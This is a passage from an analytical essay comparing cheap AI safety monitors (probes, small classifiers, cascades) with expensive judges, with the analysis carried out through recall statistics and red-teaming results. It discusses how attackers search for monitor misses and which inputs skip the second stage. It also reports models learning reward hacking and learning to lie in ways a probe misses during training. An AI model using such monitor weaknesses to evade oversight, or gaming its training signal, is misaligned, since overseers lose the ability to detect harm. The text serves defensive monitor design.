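| Cases | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% | not given |
| 63 transcripts labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity 3 cases, category removed from instructions | under 50% | 95% |

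OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of the 21 severe transcripts, so its score of 97.6% means that about five of the 210 verdicts were too low. Those five could all come from one transcript or from five different ones, although the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, took the score to mean 20 transcripts out of 21. Because the sample is small, even a perfect score on all 21 transcripts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 13%.

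The last row comes from a test of how the monitor handles kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI assigned each case to a category, removed all or almost all of that category from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of severe cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. It usually detected a problem but underestimated its severity. This supports thezvi's reading that the monitor catches flagrant misbehaviour of the kinds OpenAI expects and is less reliable on other misbehaviour.

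These underestimates become misses when they fall below the cut-off for human review. Of 100 severe cases of an unfamiliar kind, people would see fewer than 50 if they reviewed only those rated 3 or 4, and about 95 if they also reviewed those rated 2.

Reviewing low-severity flags as well as high-severity ones would take much more work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the monitor flagged Astra's work 34 times at severity 3 or higher and rated another 13.6% of tasks, about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2. Including these would multiply the number of cases to review by more than 200. Adding only severity 2 would take less work, but the card doesn't give separate figures for the two levels. At the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI planned to add stages that pick out severity 1 or 2 transcripts when the behaviour looks new or unusual.

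The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report how often the monitor flagged real transcripts, but they give no newer figure for how many severe cases it caught. The monitor raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Astra may behave better, but the flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's recall halved. Astra's card reports that its written reasoning, which OpenAI used to judge these cases, reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. Astra also did better in most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, so lower recall probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

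The newer card also shows that near-perfect recall on one synthetic test is weak evidence of high recall on another. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a programming test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught fewer than half of the cases, even when the instructions did not ask Astra to hide this. Disabling a security system leaves clearer evidence than deliberate failure, which can look like an honest mistake.

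### Cases on which judges disagree

People also disagree about borderline cases, which could explain the 69% figure. If a second expert would rate only 69% of those 63 transcripts as severity 3, the monitor would be as good as that expert, and its excess error would be about zero. OpenAI gives no second set of human ratings, so the size of the excess error is unknown.

Some later evidence supports this objection. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra checked whether an agent asked for confirmation unnecessarily. When staff read the transcripts, they found that flaws in the test caused most of the apparent misses. In some, the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed the user's approval.

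The objection is much weaker against the category-removal test, where the drop came from changing the monitor's instructions while keeping the same cases. Any borderline cases among them would not explain the result. If the test contained clear and borderline cases in the same proportions as the two labelled sets, the monitor with full instructions would have rated about 76% of them severe. Without the relevant category, it rated fewer than half severe.

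Ambiguity doesn't explain Karne's leaks either. Two people read 200 answers to the softened requests, alongside the original requests. One rated 194 of the 200 harmful, and the other rated only 198 of the answers but found all of them harmful.

The same two people also labelled 300 responses as complying, refusing or avoiding the question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.95 with each other but only 0.60 and 0.63 with the Claude judge. Most of their disagreements with Claude were over responses that it labelled as avoiding the question and they labelled as complying. A disagreement between a model and a person is therefore weak evidence that a case is ambiguous. Two people should label a sample independently before a developer dismisses a monitor's misses as borderline.

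Missing a case can have serious consequences even when the case is ambiguous. Two human reviewers who disagree about a transcript can discuss it or ask a third. But if the monitor rates it 2 and people review only transcripts rated 3 or 4, any harm in it goes unnoticed.

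## Adversarial inputs

Karne fixed the wording of the softened requests before testing any monitor on them. A real attacker can notice which requests fail and keep rewriting them until one gets through. Because the attacker needs only one miss, a monitor's average miss rate is a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

### Why an average doesn't describe a search

Suppose that a monitor misses one harmful attempt in 1,000. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

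1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the miss rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to forecast the worst of many queries to a language model. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the result is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A monitor with 99.9% recall would therefore give way to a patient attacker 95% of the time. Holding that attacker to a 5% chance would require a miss rate of about one in 58,000.

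Repeated attempts also magnify the monitor's excess error over the judge. A judge that missed one attempt in 100,000 would have only a 3% chance of letting at least one of the 3,000 through. The monitor's excess error grows from about 0.1 percentage points on a single attempt to 92 points over 3,000.

Real attempts to evade a monitor aren't independent. Variations on one bad idea tend to fail together, so 3,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. But attackers also learn from their failures, and they can reuse or share whatever works. After one success, the monitor's recall on that attacker's traffic may drop to almost nothing, while its average recall across all attackers hardly changes.

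Developers can limit an attacker's attempts by closing accounts that are flagged too often. If they close an account after ten flags, each account has about a 1% chance of getting an attack past the monitor first, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. False alarms limit how strict this rule can be. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless customer who sends 10,000 requests would also collect about ten flags.

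### Whether a cheap monitor is easier to beat

A judge can miss things too, so the search argument alone doesn't show that replacing the judge makes an attack easier. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The monitor passes some harmful inputs that the judge would catch.
2. An attacker can find such inputs.
3. Finding them takes less effort than finding inputs that get past the judge.

The monitor and judge almost certainly disagree somewhere, since even the student models that Stanton and colleagues trained did not fully match their teachers on the training images. Attackers can probably find some of these disagreements if they have enough attempts and can tell whether an attempt worked. Apollo Research, for example, found attacks that got past Claude Code's classifier. Attackers may not even need a classifier error, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the software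 around their classifiers could also let attacks through, though such a bug would defeat an expensive judge as well.

An attack that succeeds can still make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two disguised attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

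The premise that the monitor is easier to beat than the judge is doubtful, though some theory supports it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and Gluch, 2025) shows that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain adversarial prompts from benign ones. This fits the idea that a filter much weaker than the model can miss content that the model can interpret. But the result establishes only that such models exist, and it concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't directly cover probes.

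Long reasoning is part of what makes a judge expensive, and it seems to help against attacks only when the attacker can't read it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that open reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, but that the effect reversed if the attacker could read the reasoning. They did not test models acting as judges. If the result carries over, a developer who wants the judge's extra robustness has to keep its reasoning hidden.

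Larger guard models do not always perform better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guard models and finds that the smaller version did better in two families. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. Accuracy for all ten guards was lower on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones, with drops of 6.3 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, although its overall accuracy was the highest. However, the prompts were fixed, and even the larger guards were cheap to run compared with a frontier model.

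### Four systems under attack

The most relevant test with live attackers is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. They compare four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The oldest system has two classifiers, one for the user's request and one that reads only the model's answer. The next uses a single "exchange classifier", built on Claude Haiku 3.5, that reads the request and answer together. The third is a cascade that puts a smaller classifier in front of one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest, which is the production system, uses a linear probe on the guarded model's activations to check every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

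Anthropic offered red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) up to $35,000 for attacks that worked across eight questions about these weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Language models graded the answers.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
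|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The intervals follow from the counts, on the assumption that discoveries are independent.

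The production system is the cheapest and has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, the opposite of what one would expect if cheap monitors were much easier to beat. But that rate is based on a single discovery, and the interval around it, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, includes the oldest system's 0.0187. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

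There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer systems, as a group, are more robust than the oldest. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. If all four were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least that large in this direction about 4% of the time. The comparison doesn't show which of the three newer systems is most robust.

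The systems also guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first, Opus 4 for the middle two, and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. It also stopped charging attempts against a credit. Free attempts may encourage casual ones, which would lower the rate per attempt even if the system were no stronger. The practice questions, however, probably helped attackers.

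The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of effort. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, making about 114 attempts an hour, and the successful attack took 30 hours to find. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked on all the questions. The count of five apparently excludes these attacks.

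Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system adds about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4 and cuts refusals by 87% from the 0.38% rate of the original system published in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is just under a third. Both middle systems refused less often than the production system does.

The comparison is also limited as a test of whether the judge is harder to beat, because the exchange classifier is still a small Claude model that gives quick verdicts, even though it costs about 43 times as much as the production system. Nobody red-teamed a human expert or a frontier model reasoning at length on the same questions. The results do show that a cheap first stage can be added without making a system noticeably easier to attack.

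### Tests that may flatter probes

In an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers, partly on attacks that red-teamers had written against other models without access to the probes or knowledge of them. They warned that probes might do worse relative to the classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

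The 2026 red-teaming partly addresses this concern, since attackers faced a live system that included a probe and could learn from the system's refusals. But they did not attack the probe alone, and the direct comparison between probe and classifiers still comes from about 7,000 stored exchanges. On those exchanges, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller external classifier and almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

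The probe was more useful in combination with another monitor than its miss rate alone suggests. Its ranking of the stored attacks correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. If two monitors each miss 2% of attacks, 2% get past both when their errors coincide, but only 0.04% do when their errors are independent. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The team chose the weights using the test data, which biases the result in favour of the combination, though equal weights did nearly as well.

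Low correlation between the two parts' misses on stored attacks doesn't guarantee low correlation on new ones. An attacker searching for weaknesses in the combined system would look for inputs that both parts miss, and these can exist even if the stored set contains very few.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is more difficult than tricking it into a bad answer. The evidence is mixed. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Karne's study found that softer wording alone lowered the harm reading in Gemma's activations.

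### When the monitor's score becomes a reward

An attacker changes only the input, but training changes the monitored model itself and can teach it to evade the monitor even if no one intends this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If a monitor supplies part of the rating, training favours good answers but also bad answers that the monitor wrongly passes.

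Training also searches on a large scale. Each long run in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) involved about 102,000 answers. A monitor error that initially occurred once in 1,000 answers would occur about 100 times in such a run, even if training didn't make it more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect before probes were in common use as monitors. Their expensive judge was a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, with 6 billion parameters. They trained cheaper reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, and then optimized a language model against the cheap ones. In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the cheap reward model picks its favourite.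 The judge's average score for the chosen answers, measured from the starting point, follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the cheap model, and d measures how far the selected answers differ from the language model's ordinary answers, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The judge's score rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting level at α/β, while the cheap model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using n up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and then confirmed it up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

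The judge's score generally rose higher with larger reward models, which supports the premise that cheaper monitors are easier to exploit. If the cheap model's errors were ordinary, independent random noise, selection would raise the judge's score more slowly but never lower it. The fall in the judge's score suggests that the errors have a pattern that optimization can exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work varied the amount of training data for the cheap models but gave no explicit law for its effect. Without one, a developer can't simply calculate how many of the judge's labels a monitor needs before it is safe to optimize against.

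### Probes and judges as training signals

Wong and colleagues directly tested how much patterned errors matter. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could earn full marks by cheating on the tests. They penalized answers flagged by a monitor, which was either a probe or a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, and repeated each experiment ten times. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating.

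The team also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Accuracy before training therefore poorly predicted how well a monitor worked during training. Because the simulated monitors' errors were random, the model could not learn which cheats would go unpunished. At 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

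Four language-model judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

Another result is evidence against the assumption that the judge is harder to fool. In three of the runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy dropped by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in training dropped by 30% to 34%. The margins of error are wide, but many of the answers that fooled one judge also fooled the others, including GLM 5.1. Replacing the monitor with a better judge would not have recovered most of the loss.

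Probes can also fail because training changes the model's activations. The model first exploited errors that the probe already had. Later its activations shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score on the trained model than on the original. A probe trained on examples from three earlier runs prevented cheating when the team repeated those runs. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the first probe.

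In another task, the model could raise its score by inventing facts in short biographies. The probe detected 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the behaviour became established.

Light penalties failed to stop the cheating. At the heaviest setting, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them stopped the shift in activations, but the model could still cheat in ways the probe already missed.

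A study of lying shows how closely a model can learn a monitor's errors. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to help label answers for training. An honest answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the probe has recall r, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r,

which is more than 1 only when r is below one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss should therefore have stayed honest at any higher recall. In fact, with reinforcement learning, more than 85% of answers became deceptive once recall fell below about 70% to 75%. The model had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the probe missed from those it caught.

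The model stayed honest when the detector had higher recall or when training strongly penalized moving away from the original model. Deception also stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. This method never tests the model's new answers on the detector, so training has little chance to find the detector's errors.

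Wehner and Fritz (2025) report a similar result in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, using fixed pairs that a probe had ranked. The share of toxic responses from a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe still separated toxic responses from others with an AUROC of 0.977. They ran the experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

Developers can also keep updating the probe during training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed probe soon satisfied it completely but remained harmful. When the team refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. On a separate honesty test, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. New probes fitted after training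 still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

The models became less harmful partly because they became less coherent. They rarely refused harmful requests outright, and a large share of their responses to these requests was disrupted text. The honesty training did not have this effect. A low harm score from a monitor would not show whether a model had learned to decline or had stopped making sense.

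The most favourable result for cheap rewards so far comes from work on factual errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, then used them to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. Over 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini. The resulting system made 58% fewer false claims by Gemini's count. Much of that reduction came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, and the same set-up reduced false claims by about 31% even with an untrained model.

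During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not improve its score by shifting its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes, but Gemini's verdicts indicate that it mostly learned the intended behaviour. Prasad and colleagues caution that further optimization might change this.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used in training. The second monitor may share the first one's weaknesses, since Wong and colleagues also measured losses in judges that were not used in training. The developer also needs correct labels for the trained model's answers, because a miss rate measured before training is based on answers the model may no longer give.

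## What a two-stage system never shows the judge

In a cascade, a cheap monitor selects the inputs that deserve a closer look, and a judge decides which of those are harmful. In the usual design, the judge reads only what the monitor flags, so every harmful input that the monitor passes as safe gets through the whole system.

### The recall of a cascade

Let r₁ be the share of harmful inputs that the first stage escalates, and r₂ the share of those escalated inputs that the second stage flags. The system catches a harmful input only if both stages flag it, so

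cascade recall = r₁ × r₂.

Since r₂ can't exceed 1, the cascade's recall can't exceed r₁, however good the second stage is.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. The first stage escalates 900 of the harmful ones. The judge flags 873 of those, and would have flagged 77 of the 100 it never receives. If the judge read everything, its recall would be 95%. The cascade's recall is 0.9 × 0.97 = 87.3%. Replacing the judge with a perfect one would raise recall to 90%, the maximum possible with this first stage. Improving the first stage so that it escalates 980 harmful exchanges would raise recall to 95%, if the original judge still flagged 97% of them.

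The cascade's excess error on harmful inputs is the share that the first stage holds back, multiplied by the share of those that the judge would have caught:

(1 − r₁) × (judge's recall on the inputs held back) = 0.1 × 0.77 = 7.7 percentage points.

With the perfect judge, the gap between the cascade and the judge it replaces grows to 10 points, even though the cascade catches more than before, because a perfect judge would have caught all 100 exchanges that the first stage held back. Upgrading the judge therefore widens the gap. The developer can't see this in the cascade's records, which contain no verdict from the judge on anything the first stage held back.

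False-positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the cascade's main advantage apart from lower cost. Suppose the first stage escalates 5% of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, or 49,950. If the judge wrongly flags 500 of these and would have wrongly flagged another 499 among the rest, the cascade raises about half as many false alarms as the judge would alone.

A two-stage system can instead flag an exchange when either stage does. It then catches 977 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, more than the judge catches alone. But it also flags 50,449 harmless ones, and the judge still has to read the 949,150 exchanges that the first stage did not flag. To make this rule usable, the developer has to tighten both thresholds. Karne's pairs of monitors lost most of their advantage when each pair was allowed only as many false alarms as a single monitor.

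Averaging the two scores is a compromise. If the monitor gives a harmful exchange 0.05 and the judge gives it 0.99, the average is 0.52 and a threshold of 0.5 catches it, but a judge's score of 0.9 would have been too low. Averaging can also flag an exchange that the judge correctly scored as harmless, since a monitor's score of 0.9 and a judge's score of 0.2 average 0.55. A high judge score can offset a low monitor score only if the judge reads the exchange. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages two scores, but only for exchanges that its probe has already escalated, so r₁ still limits its recall.

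### Choosing what to escalate

How much the judge can correct depends on which scores the monitor sends it. Suppose the monitor in the example gives these scores:

| Monitor's score | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100 | 949,050 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 48,950 |
| Above 0.8 | 700 | 1,000 |

The simplest rule sends the judge everything the monitor scores above a single threshold, here 0.2. The judge can then clear the monitor's false alarms but can't catch its misses, because it never sees them.

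A second rule uses two thresholds. The system passes anything that scores below 0.2, flags anything above 0.8, and sends only the rest to the judge. This makes sense when obvious harm is common enough to take up much of the judge's time.

The developer can also fix a budget and escalate the most uncertain few per cent of traffic. "Most uncertain" may mean closest to a score of 0.5, which in this example selects nearly the same exchanges as the two thresholds. It may also mean closest to the median score, on the theory that inputs in the middle of the ranking are the hardest for the monitor to classify.

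For the table below, suppose the judge catches 690 of the 700 harmful exchanges that score above 0.8 and 183 of the 200 that score in the middle range. Suppose also that 400 of its false alarms fall in the middle range. Under the median rule, the monitor itself flags anything that scores above 0.8.

| Rule | Judge reads | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 1,000,000 | 950 | 999 |
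| Escalate above 0.2 | 50,850 | 873 | 500 |
| Escalate from 0.2 to 0.8 | 49,150 | 883 | 1,400 |
| Escalate the 5% nearest the median | 50,000 | about 704 | about 1,026 |

The two-threshold rule catches ten more harmful exchanges than the single threshold because those exchanges no longer go to the judge, which had cleared them by mistake. In Anthropic's March test of auto mode, similar mistakes by the second stage raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

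The median rule fails because harmful exchanges are rare. About 95% of this traffic is harmless and scores below 0.2, so the median exchange is harmless. The rule uses the judge's whole budget on exchanges near that median, which include perhaps five harmful ones by chance.

None of these rules deals with the 100 harmful exchanges that score below 0.2. These are confident misses, meaning that the monitor scores them as clearly safe. A score near the threshold means that the monitor's learned features give mixed evidence, as they might for a question about poisons from someone who could be a novelist. A confident miss arises when those features strongly indicate that the input is safe, or when the monitor has never learned the feature that matters. In both cases, the score doesn't distinguish the input from a harmless one, such as a request for a recipe.

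Uncertainty-based rules therefore tend to send the judge ambiguous cases, where it may add little. In the earlier example with three classes of input, the monitor and judge disagreed on 30% of ambiguous insults, but each was right half the time, so the monitor's excess error was zero. The weapons requests that the monitor let through would reach the judge only if their scores happened to be middling.

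### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested an uncertainty rule on real monitors. Their probes detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, records of tool use and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which use roughly a million times as much compute.

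The team built the cascade by ranking all inputs by probe score, sending the fraction nearest the median to a language model, and averaging the two scores for those inputs. Every other input kept its probe score. They also tried sending the inputs with the highest or lowest probe scores, and using the language model's score alone or the larger of the two scores, but sending the inputs nearest the median and averaging worked most consistently.

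Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of inputs gave the same AUROC as using it on all of them, with 40% of the compute. Adding a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters to the probe improved the result even though that model did worse than the probe on its own, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Adding a prompted model of the same size made the result much worse. The best monitor in the comparison, Llama 3.3 70B with a written prompt, did better alone than in any cascade, though some cascades came close with much less compute.

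The median rule did well here partly because the team made half of each test set high-stakes and half low-stakes, which put the median near the point where the two groups' scores meet. In real traffic, the median would fall somewhere quite different. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the rule in deployment, where they expect a high-stakes verdict to trigger further checks.

They suggest instead that a probe used as a first filter could operate at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where its recall is much higher than the 43% it reached at 1%. That would leave fewer confident misses, but the second stage would have to read 20% to 40% of harmless traffic. Because the probe costs almost nothing to run, the savings depend almost entirely on how much traffic it keeps from the second stage, so the cascade could cut the cost of running the second stage on everything by at most a factor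 of five.

The team also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand to see what misleads the probe. In one, a user asks whether it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes until the team removed the word "emergency". A judge could easily correct that false alarm.

Most of the other failures were more dangerous because the probe scored high-stakes prompts too low. Jokes sometimes lowered the score, and so did ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when the user first asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. Phrases such as "minor wound" could also lower the score even when the situation was serious, which the team traced to the wording of the synthetic training data.

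Whether a cascade would lose these prompts depends on how far their scores fell, and the examples don't show how common such failures are. The probes' scores were also too low in general. An input with a score of 0.3 usually had a more than 30% chance of being labelled high-stakes by GPT-4o, the judge. A developer who centred the escalated band on 0.5, assuming that was the point of greatest uncertainty, would therefore have set it too high. The probes did worst on a collection of mental-health texts, where they were poorly calibrated and performed worse than nearly every language-model monitor. The team does not know why the probes did so badly on these texts.

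One remedy is to retrain the probes. Adding just 32 labelled examples of the kind of data they would be used on improved their average AUROC, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70B model. But to fix a particular confident miss this way, the developer first has to find examples of it, and the system won't send those to the judge based on the probe's score.

### When the cascade beats its second stage

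In their 2025 work on reusing a model's internal representations, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that adding a weak first stage sometimes performed slightly better than using a strong second stage alone. This seems odd, because a cascade can't catch anything that its first stage doesn't pass on.

Their second stage was their strongest classifier, a fully trained version of the large model. They tried several first stages, including probes, smaller language models and a copy of the large model with only its last layer retrained. Each cascade used a single threshold and treated everything below it as harmless. The tests included about 4,000 disguised questions about dangerous biology and about 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked earlier systems.

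The best first stages cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. In the team's illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as the large model and the retrained layer costs 4.25%. To keep the whole cascade at 10% of the large model's cost, the probe could pass on 9.9% of harmless traffic to the large model, and the retrained layer could pass on 5.75%. The retrained layer was generally the better filter, but the probe did better at budgets below 5% because running the retrained layer used up nearly all the budget.

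The team thinks some cascades beat the large classifier because the two stages' errors were uncorrelated. Suppose a loose first stage does not pass on five harmful inputs that the judge would have caught, but also screens out half of the harmless inputs that the judge would have wrongly flagged. The developer can then lower the judge's threshold until the number of false alarms is the same as before. If the lower threshold catches more than five additional harmful inputs, the cascade catches more than the judge would alone, with the same number of false alarms. This would not work if both stages flagged the same harmless inputs, because the first stage would then pass on exactly the ones that the judge wrongly flags.

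This explanation is plausible, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* later also found that a probe ranked attacks differently from an external classifier. But the benefit appeared only when the first threshold was low. At high thresholds, a cascade could do worse than its first stage alone, because the cascade discarded everything below the threshold, while the first stage alone could accept more false alarms in return for higher recall.

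The improvement also depends on the inputs staying the same. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reliably make the weak stage score a prompt as safe never has to get past the strong one. The number of lost inputs in the example would then rise above five, because the attacker would send more like them. The study didn't test any of its cascades against attackers who could adapt to them.

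They suggest two improvements. The system could use the first stage's score in the final verdict, or it could sort inputs into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and send only the unsure ones to the judge. Both could make better use of the judge, but neither would catch a harmful input that the first stage had classed as definitely harmless.

### Hesitation as a sign of a hard case

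The case for escalating uncertain inputs is stronger if attacks tend to produce uncertainty. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they often do, at least in diffusion language models. These models start with a masked text and fill it in over many steps, revising the whole passage as they go instead of writing one word after another, so a probe can score the same exchange at every step.

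The first stage of Liu and colleagues' system is a linear probe that counts hesitation steps, the steps at which its score lies close to the boundary between safe and harmful. If the count exceeds a limit, the system escalates the prompt to the second stage. The count predicted the probe's errors well. On one model, the probe's F1 was about 90% for prompts with no hesitation and between 55% and 77% for those with the most. Hesitation also worked better than the language model's uncertainty about which words to write. When Liu and colleagues used hesitation to choose which half of the prompts in one dataset to escalate, the second stage was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on those prompts than the first, compared with about seven points when they used the language model's uncertainty.

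The second stage in this study is only a larger probe, with up to 1.6 million parameters, so the study compares two cheap monitors and doesn't include an expensive judge. It still directly tests which prompts a system escalates when it uses uncertainty to decide. About 47% of the test prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, are adversarial. Among the escalated prompts, 64% to 88% were adversarial, depending on the model and the second stage.

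That result describes the escalated prompts. The average number of parameters the system used per prompt also gives an estimate of the share of adversarial prompts it escalated. The table covers the simpler of the two second stages, and each arrow goes from the value for the linear probe alone to the value for the full system.

| Monitored model | Prompts escalated | Adversarial prompts escalated | Recall on harmful prompts | False-positive rate |
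|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 32% | 46% | 78.3% → 81.9% | 9.4% → 6.4% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 24% | 42% | 84.2% → 84.9% | 9.3% → 6.4% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 25% | 43% | 84.2% → 85.1% | 10.1% → 6.8% |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 11% | 18% | 66.8% → 74.0% | 9.6% → 8.3% |

More than half of the adversarial prompts never reached the second stage on any of the four models. Some of them were harmless, and the linear probe classified many of the others correctly, so this isn't a miss rate. Among prompts that caused no hesitation at all, 38% to 46% were adversarial, slightly below the share in the whole collection. Adversarial prompts are more likely than ordinary ones to cause hesitation, but many cause none.

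The last two columns also show that on two of the models, false alarms fell by about a third while recall rose by less than one percentage point. On those models, escalation mostly cleared harmless prompts that had looked suspicious. Recall rose by seven points on LLaDA-2.0-mini, where the linear probe had been weakest, so escalation can also catch harmful prompts that the first stage missed. The results don't show how many of the remaining misses were never escalated and how many the second stage got wrong.

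Nobody wrote these prompts to defeat this monitor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who kept hesitation low could avoid the second stage, leaving only the linear probe to check the prompt.

### OpenAI's two tiers

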